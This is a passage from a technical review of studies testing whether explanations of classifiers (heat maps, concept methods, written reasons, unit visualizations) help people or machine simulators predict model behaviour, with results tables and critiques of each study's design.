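Two of the other image studies had similar results. Biessmann and Refiano ran their classifier on the same partly hidden faces that people had seen. Its accuracy wasn't consistently higher with any of the three methods, though people did clearly better with one. Kim and colleagues scored Grad-CAM's maps by how well they located the object in the picture, and found almost no correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the predictions. For text, Nguyen had found a moderate correlation between an automatic score and human predictions,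 but the highlighted words in that study could have revealed the answer.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether simpler heat maps were more useful, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Simpler maps helped more on the huskies and wolves, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive, and complexity didn't explain the failure on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heat map shows which regions of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features in those regions matter. Knowing the region is enough if the background decides the output, but a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. To test this explanation, they used a program that approximates human judgement to score how similar the regions each method highlighted for the two classes looked. The regions for the two foxes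 were more similar than those for the huskies and wolves, and across all methods and scenarios, higher similarity went with lower Utility.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. But in their own figures, integrated gradients significantly improved predictions on the leaves despite a similarity score of 0.411, higher than any method's score on the foxes. The study also has only three scenarios, so anything else that sets the foxes apart, such as a classifier with no simple rule to find, would produce much the same correlation.

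### Showing what as well as where

Concept explanations are meant to supply information that heat maps leave out. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as "shovel". An ordinary heat map doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method finds that the output depended mainly on two concepts, which the researchers describe as dirt and ski pants. The network's training photographs of shovels often show dirt, or people in winter clothes clearing snow.

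To find such concepts, CRAFT takes many crops of the images that the network assigns to a class and records the activity of one layer on each crop. This gives a table $\mathbf{A}$ with a row for each crop and a column for each channel of the layer, and no negative numbers. The method then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product comes close to the original:

$$\min_{\mathbf{U} \ge 0,\; \mathbf{W} \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \mathbf{A} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}} \bigr\rVert_F^2$$

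Each column of $\mathbf{W}$ is a concept, a pattern of activity that recurs across crops, and $\mathbf{U}$ records how strongly each crop shows each concept. People see the crops with the highest values in $\mathbf{U}$ for a concept and work out what they have in common. To estimate how important each concept is, CRAFT weakens the concepts by random amounts, feeds the altered activity through the rest of the network, and measures how much of the variation in the output involves each one. It also draws a separate heat map for each concept and can generate synthetic images that activate the concept strongly, a technique also used to study single units.

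Fel and colleagues, several of whom developed the Utility score, tested CRAFT in the same three scenarios. They also tested ACE, an older concept method that groups image segments by the activity they produce, and a version of CRAFT without the concept heat maps.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat map in the earlier test | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
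| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the biased classifier, people who studied CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of its outputs in the three sessions, so they had almost worked out its rule. On the leaf images, CRAFT's advantage over the best heat maps is too small to mean much.

On the foxes, all three concept explanations scored lower than every heat map. Concepts should have helped most there if heat maps had failed because they don't show what the classifier detects. So either CRAFT's concepts did not capture the difference the network used to tell the foxes apart, or the lack of this information was not the main problem. Fel and colleagues say only that the scenario needs more work.

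The comparison also reuses the earlier participants' scores, both for the heat maps and for the group without explanations. Colin and colleagues designed the test to allow this, so evaluating a new method costs only about $50 per scenario. But participants recruited later may be better or worse at the task, and any such difference would look like an effect of the method. This hardly matters for a result as large as CRAFT's on the biased classifier, but it could account for small differences.

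### Missing information and unused information

When an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, it may lack the information they need, or people may not be using the information it contains. Researchers need another method of explanation in the first case, but a clearer presentation, better instructions or more examples might be enough in the second. Most simulation studies can't distinguish the two cases because nobody knows how much information a real heat map contains.

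Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, constructed heat maps they knew to be informative. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and gave each person two tasks, with 32 examples to study in each. They excluded one participant who had misunderstood the directions.

In the model-selection task, participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled photographs. The other was trained on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "train or bus", so in effect it detected cars. Participants saw 12 new photographs and chose which model was more likely to classify each one correctly. They also answered three questions about which model a company should deploy. In the counterfactual task, participants saw a photograph, the correctly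 trained model's output on it, and a copy of the photograph with a large rectangle blurred. They predicted whether the model's output would be different for the copy.

In the model-selection task, the constructed map for a model that detected a train or bus highlighted a vehicle (or a rectangular region, if there was no vehicle), and the map for a model that didn't detect one highlighted some other object. If the two models agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. According to Im and colleagues, the difference between the two maps always indicates the correct answer for a photograph. In the counterfactual task, the map highlighted a vehicle or rectangle if the model detected a train or bus, and showed random speckles if it didn't. The speckles were meant to convey that no particular part of the image mattered, so blurring wouldn't change the output. The maps in the counterfactual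 task didn't give the answer to every question.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps, the constructed maps or no maps. Some saw maps only for the examples, and others saw them for the test images too. The p-values are for comparisons between each group and the one that saw no maps.

| Heat maps | Choosing the better model | p | Predicting the effect of blur | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
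| None | 67.8% | | 56.9% | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | .074 | 65.3% | .459 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | .906 | 63.1% | .438 |
| Constructed, examples only | 72.2% | .518 | 54.2% | .740 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | .010 | 63.3% | .398 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | .875 | 58.3% | .867 |
| Constructed, examples and test | 75.6% | .249 | 68.1% | .171 |

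No difference is significant at the threshold of .0083, which corrects for six comparisons. The study had only about six people per group. Even if every answer were independent, a gain would have to exceed 20 points to have a good chance of passing that threshold, so the results for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are weak evidence about whether these methods work.

The score of 75.6% in the last row is more informative because it doesn't depend on a comparison between small groups. These participants had maps that gave the answer to every question about a photograph, so someone who had worked out the rules would have got all 12 right. Participants had to infer the rules from the examples, and their interpretations varied widely. One thought that a model relied on "things that have smooth lines".

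In written descriptions of the models from the model-selection task, 41.7% of the people with constructed maps mentioned that one of the models wrongly reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps, but the people with constructed maps did not choose significantly better. In the counterfactual task, the output did not change when the model had detected nothing in the original photograph. Maps seem to have made this easy pattern harder to notice. Five of the six people without maps described it, but only a third of those with constructed maps and an eighth of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had maps for every image concentrated on reading each map and missed patterns across images.

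Participants also failed to use information in BagNet's maps. The reddest map shows the classifier's output by design, but participants often didn't pick it. The same was true of the linear hotel-review classifier's coefficients, which describe it exactly but left Arora and colleagues' participants close to chance. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, missing information was probably part of the problem. The features participants listed show that they used the heat maps, but a heat map doesn't show how much the model's score would fall if a feature were absent.

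Researchers can test whether people are able to use a format by giving them constructed explanations known to contain the answer. If people fail even with a constructed map, their failure with a real map of the same kind doesn't show that the real map is uninformative. Another check is to give the explanations to a machine simulator, which doesn't get tired or forget, and see whether its predictions improve. Colin and colleagues used neither check, so their result for the foxes could mean either that the maps didn't contain what the network used to tell the foxes apart or that participants couldn't see it.

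## Machines that stand in for the human reader, 2020–2026

In 2020, researchers began replacing the human participants in simulation studies with machine-learning models that receive the same kinds of examples and perform the same prediction task.

Researchers use machines in place of human readers mainly because human studies are expensive. Hase and Bansal's study was too small to detect modest gains reliably, and a large enough one would have needed many more students. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers who depend on human tests can't tune a method automatically, because every trial setting would need new participants. Machines also make experiments easier to repeat, because researchers can start a machine simulator from the same state in every condition, while a person may remember explanations from earlier conditions.

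Some machine simulators are models that researchers train on hundreds or thousands of examples so that they learn how to use an explanation. Others, which came later, are general-purpose language models that read a few examples in a prompt, much as a human participant would.

### Correcting for leakage

Hase and colleagues showed that most written explanations leak the model's answer, so they needed a way to measure what an explanation adds beyond the leak. Their target models answered common-sense questions or judged how two sentences relate, and gave a written reason. As the simulator, they trained T5, a language model, to predict a target model's outputs from the input and the explanation. They randomly left out one or the other during training so that they could later run the same simulator with both, with the input alone or with the explanation alone.

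The runs with the explanation alone identify the leaking explanations. Let $c_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the simulator is right about item $i$ when it sees the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(G_{\text{leak}} + G_{\text{no leak}}\bigr), \qquad G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\bigl(c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)\bigr)$$

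where $n_g$ is the number of items in group $g$. LAS is the ordinary simulation gain, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then averaged with equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, the simulator is right 56 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 30 percentage points. On the other 20, it is right 12 times without the explanation and 10 times with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall, correct answers rise from 68 to 90, a raw gain of 22 points, but LAS is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

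The table shows the results for explanations by people and by four target models. Accuracy is the simulator's accuracy with explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Sentence pairs: accuracy | LAS | Common sense: accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that writes a reason for every possible answer, then chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
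| Model that writes a reason, then answers from it | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model that answers and explains separately | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

On the common-sense questions, the simulator was most accurate when it saw explanations from the model that answers first, but those explanations had a slightly negative LAS. By this measure, the high accuracy came from leakage.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined, and if all but one leak, the score can be high even though the explanations are trivial. The equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on a few items. Nearly all the human explanations for the sentence pairs leaked, so the few that did not leak determined half of their score.

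Three members of Hase's team checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with the machine's results (rank correlation 0.53), but their judgements of which explanations helped agreed less well (0.29). The explanation changed the machine's result, for better or worse, on 244 items, and it changed the people's result in the same way on only 73 of them. Most often it made no difference to the people, either because they could already predict the answer from the input or because an explanation that worsened the machine's prediction didn't worsen theirs. The people had no training on the target models' outputs, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Even so, a machine's LAS for a single item is poor evidence of how the same explanation would affect a person.

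### Student models

Like Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues avoided leakage by withholding explanations during the test. They call the target model the teacher and the simulator the student. The student trains on texts labelled with the teacher's outputs. In one condition it also gets the teacher's explanations, which are the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. The student then predicts the teacher's outputs on new texts.

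A person can simply read highlighted words, but a student model needs a procedure for learning from them. Pruthi and colleagues used two:

- Attention regularisation adds a penalty when the student's attention (the weights that decide how much it draws on each word) differs from the highlighting.
- Multitask learning trains the student to predict which words the teacher's explanation highlights, as well as the teacher's output.

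They first tested both methods with highlights that people had made on film reviews. With 600 training reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as more words were randomly removed from the highlights (correlation −0.72), so the measure does respond to explanation quality.

The main experiment used a BERT model that was 93.5% accurate on film reviews. One control highlighted words at random. Another, a "trivial" explanation, encoded the answer by highlighting the first 10% of the words for a positive output and the next 10% for a negative one. The trivial explanation would get a perfect score on a test that showed explanations alongside the tested input. The table shows how often two students matched the teacher.

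| Explanation | BERT student, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | Older recurrent network, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Averaged over several students, the teacher's attention weights were the most useful explanation, followed by integrated gradients. LIME and plain gradients were among the least useful. The rankings were fairly consistent across students and training procedures (average rank correlation 0.52) and very consistent when only the student's settings changed (0.95).

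The sizes of the gains call for more caution. Pruthi and colleagues report improvements of up to 7 points for the recurrent network, but random words improved it by 4.7 points and the trivial explanation by 6.3. These two gains are not statistically significant, but much of the improvement may have come from having a second task to train on, regardless of the information the highlights gave about the teacher.

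Gains also shrank as the students saw more data. In a question-answering task, explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but did not improve it with 16,000. A student with enough examples can learn the teacher's behaviour from its outputs alone, so a zero gain doesn't mean the explanations were uninformative.

Pruthi and colleagues then ran a similar test on 30 crowd workers. Each read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the model's output on the remaining 20, which were balanced by correctness. Accuracy was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words. None of the differences is significant, and with ten people per group, only a very large difference could have been significant. The experiment gives no sign that the machines' ranking holds for people, but it is too small to show whether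 it does.

Pruthi and colleagues allowed only explanations in a form people can read. Otherwise, a student could copy the teacher perfectly from an explanation consisting of all the teacher's weights, which no person could use. But this restriction doesn't make the student read as a person does, which helps to explain why machine and human results can diverge.

### SimEvals and its human comparison

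*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced SimEvals, a way of screening explanation methods before a user study. The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers build a dataset in which each item contains exactly what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, and is labelled with the correct answer to the question that the participant would have to answer.
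2. They train a model, called an agent, on part of this dataset.
3. They measure the agent's accuracy on the rest and repeat the process for each explanation method.

Researchers can ask any question that an explanation is supposed to help with, not just what the target model will output, as long as they know the correct answers.

The first test compared the agent's predictions with those of the students in Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment on income records. After 16 training examples, the agent predicted the classifier's output 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with anchors and 82.3% without explanations. The students had scored 82%, 76% and 71%, which is the same order. But this is weak evidence that agents can stand in for people. The agent saw the explanation of the record it was tested on, so LIME's weights could reveal the output, which Hase and Bansal had prevented in their forward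 test. With 1,000 training examples the agent reached 100%, as one would expect if it had learned to add up the weights. The students' results also weren't precise enough to rank LIME above anchors.

The two new human studies are more informative. In both, 20 crowd workers per kind of explanation answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions. The first study was a counterfactual task about a model that priced furniture from its height and length. Participants saw an item, its price and an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. In the second, participants saw plots of explanations of a model's income predictions for 1,000 people and had to say whether the model's training data contained an error. In the faulty datasets, some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average age.

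| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture prices | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Furniture prices | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Furniture prices | Additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Furniture prices | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Faulty data | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty data | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

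The furniture figures are for an agent trained on 16 examples, about as many as the people had. An additive model sums a separately learned curve for each feature, and its scores are each feature's contribution to the sum.

LIME suits the furniture question because its weights approximate how the price changes near the item, so the sign of the weight on length usually gives the answer. A SHAP score shows how much the item's current length adds to its price, but the price may not move in the same direction if the length increases. The agent learned to use the sign of the LIME weight from a handful of examples. Many participants did too, but others did not, and scores varied much more in the LIME group than in the other groups. For faulty data, SHAP and the additive model helped both the agent and the people more than LIME did.

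The agent correctly identified the useful explanations in both studies but was much worse at indicating how useful they would be to people. With LIME, the agent detected faulty data 76% of the time, nearly nine percentage points more than with the model's outputs alone, but people with LIME scored 48%, about chance. The researchers say only large differences between agents are likely to carry over to people.

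The human results also depended on choices that the agent couldn't have informed. In pilot studies, people struggled with three or more features, so the researchers cut the furniture task to two. A fuller definition of "importance score" also led participants to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the instructions. People given the same explanations but the original instructions might well have done worse.

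### Language models as simulators

An agent trained for a single task can learn any pattern that links explanations to answers. A general-purpose language model has to interpret the explanation with only a few examples to guide it, which makes it a closer substitute for a person.

Mills and colleagues built ALMANACS as a standard test for comparing explanation methods. The target models were two open language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which answered yes/no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests. Mills and colleagues chose questions without objectively correct answers, so that a simulator couldn't predict a model's answer just by working out the correct one. Each question came from a template with five blanks. The test questions used some phrases that never appeared in the training questions, so a simulator couldn't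 just interpolate between known cases. For each topic, they selected the 15 templates on which generalising was hardest.

The simulator was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions, each with the target model's probability of answering yes and an explanation. It then estimated the probability of yes for the new question, without an explanation. One of the scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

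$$D = y\ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

where $y$ is the target model's probability of yes and $\tilde{y}$ is the simulator's estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate and rises as the estimate gets worse. Estimating 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 gives about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model answered differently, the model's own written reasons, its attention weights and integrated gradients. Averaged over all topics, none of them helped GPT-4 predict the model's answers better than the same ten examples without explanations. On questions about the risks of advanced AI, GPT-4's score for predicting the smaller model was 0.10 without explanations and between 0.09 and 0.11 with them (lower is better). Always predicting the model's average answer scored 0.15, so GPT-4 learned something from the examples.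 Explanations helped in some cases, such as when the contrasting questions lowered the score for the larger model on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, but the gains didn't hold across topics.

This null result is more convincing than most null results from human studies because Mills and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explanations known to be correct, and its predictions improved. GPT-4 could therefore use good explanations, which suggests that the tested ones lacked the information it needed. Im and colleagues had run the equivalent check on people, many of whom failed to use correct heat maps. Mills and colleagues also found GPT-4's results broadly consistent with those of human simulators, with some disagreements, and recommend the test as a complement to human studies.

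*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025) used language models as simulators to compare concept explanations of text classifiers, similar to CRAFT's explanations of image classifiers. The researchers described each concept by listing the words that activate it most strongly or by matching it to a label from a set written by another language model. The simulator read a description of the classification task and, in some conditions, the most important concepts for each class. In most conditions it also saw 20 texts with the target model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. It then predicted the outputs on 20 new texts without explanations. Half of the texts were ones the target model had misclassified.

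Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. The settings covered four datasets, five versions of the target models, five ways of finding concepts, and different prompts and random samples. Accuracies from different settings aren't comparable, so they treated each setting as a vote. A method beat another if it won at least half of their matched comparisons, and its rank depended on how many other methods it beat. Each vote reflects only which method won, so getting one more answer right out of 20 counts as much as getting ten more right.

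The best methods were non-negative matrix factorisation (which CRAFT uses), sparse autoencoders (which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large learned set) and independent component analysis. Two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, scored worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues present their test as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, and do not claim that it replaces people. They cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with human ones.

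### Two ways to score without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026 by a team led by Poché, repeats ConSim with different target models and finds much the same ranking, with sparse autoencoders first and the two older methods again at the bottom. The replication used 50 random samples for each setting and combined them in groups of five, so each score is based on 100 predictions instead of 20.

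The team then extended the test to LIME's word weights and to written reasons. The simulators were four open language models with about 8 to 15 billion parameters. Three of them averaged between 64% and 68% accuracy, and the concept explanations generally raised this by only one to three points. Word weights helped one of the three, and written reasons helped none of them reliably. Every kind of explanation lowered the accuracy of the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B.

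The team suspected that the simulators were mostly solving the classification task themselves, so it gave them only the task description and the class names, without examples or explanations. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70%, although always giving the true label would have scored only 50%.

To score 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the target model's errors. A simulator with no information about the model can match some of them, because the same text can mislead both. One task in the replication was to decide from a biography whether someone is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. If the biography describes a dentist who spends most of his time operating on jaws, the target model may wrongly output "surgeon". A simulator that reads the biography may also answer "surgeon", and the test counts this as a correct prediction. Such matches are presumably common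 here, because the team chose three-way tasks from classes that the target models often confuse.

Explanations rarely changed the simulators' predictions, although they could still have helped with mistakes specific to the target model. The simulators' answers under any two prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained only the task and the class names. The content of the explanations also mattered little. For the dentist class, the description of the sparse autoencoder's main concept included words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition produced a concept with the words "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. Average accuracy was 71.2% with either explanation.

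The problem is clearest with IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but it matched the target model only 45% to 53% of the time with any of the prompts. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they would disagree with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance in online comments. The team acknowledges that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The results do show that a high score is weak evidence that a simulator learned anything about the target model.

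González and colleagues had warned that people do the same. Balancing by correctness only partly fixes this, because a simulator that judges the texts for itself can still score well if it makes the same mistakes as the target model.

ConSim anticipated part of this problem and ran some of its tests with anonymous class names. In the biography task, "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" would become "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2". A simulator can no longer answer from the biography alone. It has to work out what each label means from the examples or the explanations, and some prompts contain no examples.

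This created another shortcut. The replication study added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. To explain why the target model chose Class_2, it gives the concept "surgeon". This adds nothing for someone who already knows the class names, and when the names were visible, the baseline changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. When the names were hidden, it raised accuracy by 13.8 points and beat every real concept method, finishing 2.2 points ahead of the sparse autoencoder. The simulator had learned that Class_2 meant "surgeon" and classified the new biographies itself.

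Real explanations can also reveal what the hidden labels mean. A concept described as "Dentistry" and "teeth" identifies Class_0 almost as well as the word "dentist" does. From the two differences above, the sparse autoencoder's own gain with hidden names was about 11.6 points, and the test can't show how much of that came from decoding the labels. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them. The explanations leaked the meaning of the labels, which differs from ordinary label leakage because the simulator never saw an explanation of the text it was tested on.

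The team makes five recommendations:

- Test on extra inputs that the target model gets wrong, so that the score reflects its particular behaviour.
- Include a baseline such as classes-as-concepts, which reveals the labels and nothing else. A method that can't beat it hasn't shown that it explains the model.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Use enough random samples for stable scores, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
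- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The simulators in this study were small and answered without a reasoning step, and the team warns that larger models may behave differently. A more capable model might be better at imitating a classifier it disagrees with, but it would also be better at solving the task, so it's unclear whether the scores would rise or fall.

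### When a machine's gain says something about people

A gain from a machine simulator is good evidence that the explanations contain usable information about the target model, as long as the simulator can't get the answer another way. That requires withholding the explanation of the tested input, using a task the simulator can't simply solve, and checking that random or label-revealing explanations don't produce the same gain. Pruthi and colleagues' student models met the first condition, and their controls show how much the third matters. The SimEvals comparison with Hase and Bansal's students failed the first, and ConSim's prompts with hidden class names failed the third. ALMANACS meets the first two conditions by design, and it found that the explanations did not help.

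There is little direct evidence on whether people can use the same information. The best comes from the SimEvals studies of furniture and faulty data, where groups of people differed by more than 20 points when agents differed by more than 30. Smaller gains for machines have not carried over to people. LIME gave agents a nine-point advantage on faulty data, but people who used it performed at chance. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, attention beat random highlights by about three points for the machine simulator, but crowd workers showed no such advantage. Most reported gains from machine simulators are this small.

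A machine's gain from explanations is more likely to apply to people if the machine learned from about as many examples as a person would see and the explanations were short enough for a person to hold in mind. The BERT student models trained on 1,000 reviews or more, while the crowd workers saw 40 explained ones. A general-purpose language model working from ten or twenty examples is closer to a person's situation, but it can compare all of them at once and doesn't forget them, whereas some human students in the 2020 experiment forgot examples.

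If a capable simulator improves with explanations known to be correct but not with the ones being tested, the tested explanations probably lack useful information, and there is little point in recruiting people to read them. That inference is weaker if the simulator had so many examples that it no longer needed explanations, or if it was solving the task itself instead of predicting the model's answers. It can also fail when people have knowledge that the simulator lacks. Hase's team, for example, understood some explanations that had confused T5.

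## Predicting when a single unit responds, 2020–2026

The studies described so far all asked people or machines to predict a model's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network by its internal parts and computations, have applied the same design to single units. Their participants see an explanation of a unit and predict how it will respond to new inputs.

Most of these studies used image classifiers, where a unit is usually a channel, which measures how well one learned pattern matches each position in the image. The researchers average its activity over all positions, so every image gets one number per unit. Many hope that if they know what makes these numbers high, they can work out how the units combine to produce the output.

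Predicting a unit's response also avoids a weakness of studies in which people predict a model's output. A unit in the middle of a network has no true label, so participants can't rely on their own opinion of the right answer.

### Example images and the two-choice task

To explain a unit, a program can search a large collection for the photographs that activate it most strongly. But things in photographs tend to occur together. The photographs that most activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

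Feature visualization is meant to solve this by making an image from scratch. A program starts with random noise, works out how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activity, and adjusts the pixels to increase that activity. After many steps, the image should contain only what activates the unit. Simple versions produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make the images look more natural or more varied. Critics suspect that these constraints also shape what the images show, so the images may not accurately represent what the unit responds to.

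Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much natural images and feature visualizations each help people predict what activates a unit in GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an image classifier. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

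The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the accuracy gap was wider, at 91% to 72%. People who knew this kind of network well did no better than laypeople, and units that experts had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

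Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. One objection to their result is that the test images were also photographs, so participants could compare photographs with photographs. They reply that people who want to understand a network mostly want to know how it behaves on natural inputs. That is a fair answer if the goal is to predict the unit's responses, but it doesn't show that participants had identified what the unit detects. Someone can pick the photograph that looks most like the references without being able to name what the references have in common. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly.

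They also took the two test photographs from opposite extremes to get the best possible performance. The 92% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people would predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

### Covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualization claim that it shows what causes a unit to respond, while photographs show only what tends to be present when it does. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with a harder version of the task. A program took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered one square of it, trying every position. It kept the two copies that activated the unit most and least, and participants had to choose the one that activated it more. For example, if they knew that the unit responded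 to a dog's eyes and not to its whole face, they should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five groups. One group saw synthetic references, another saw photographs, and a third saw a mix of both. The fourth group saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that most affected the unit's response, and the last saw no references. The table compares the results with those of the first study.

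| Reference images | Picking the more activating photograph | Picking the more activating covered copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | about 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Mixed or blurred | not tested | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference image helped about equally, and none helped much. The two lead researchers, who knew exactly what the task involved, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers on the same test.

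People scored 60% without references because some copies are easier to guess than others. A square that covers the main object usually reduces a unit's activity more than one that covers the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy with the main object in view would score about 63%, so people with reference images beat this rule by only about four points. Studies of outputs have the same problem when people can guess the true label. The researchers could detect it here because they included a group without references.

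The experiment had limits. All the covering squares were the same size, so they could not precisely cover the part of the image that mattered, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. Even so, the results do not support the claim that synthetic images show causes that photographs don't.

### Nine models and 767 units

Both studies used a single network, by then several years old. Larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have more units and may not need to use the same unit for several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with the two-choice task on nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million labelled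 photographs, and others had first trained on 400 million web images. One had been made robust to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network.

The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units from each model in the main comparison and 767 units in all. Each participant answered 40 questions, each about a different unit, and 30 people judged every unit with each kind of reference image. A unit's interpretability score was the share of correct answers. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Participants failed for reasons such as answering too quickly or missing obvious test questions, and the researchers kept recruiting until they had 63 acceptable participants per model in each condition.

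With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The differences between models were small and mostly not statistically significant. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Models that classified photographs more accurately did not have more predictable units.

Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model the researchers tested them on. They left out the vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. As earlier work had suggested, the adversarially robust model had much better synthetic images than its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still helped more.

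The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between models, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The study is therefore good evidence that a large increase in scale doesn't bring a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

### Less extreme test images

The 80% score came from the easiest version of the task, which used test photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, and then from the 95th and 85th. They made the weakly activating photographs less extreme in the same way and kept the reference images the same.

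Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th. The paper shows the size of these drops only in charts.

An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but in a collection of a million, about 10,000 activate it even more strongly. The reference images come from the very top of those, so participants could recognise a unit's few strongest images without knowing how it responds to others, including most of those that activate it fairly strongly.

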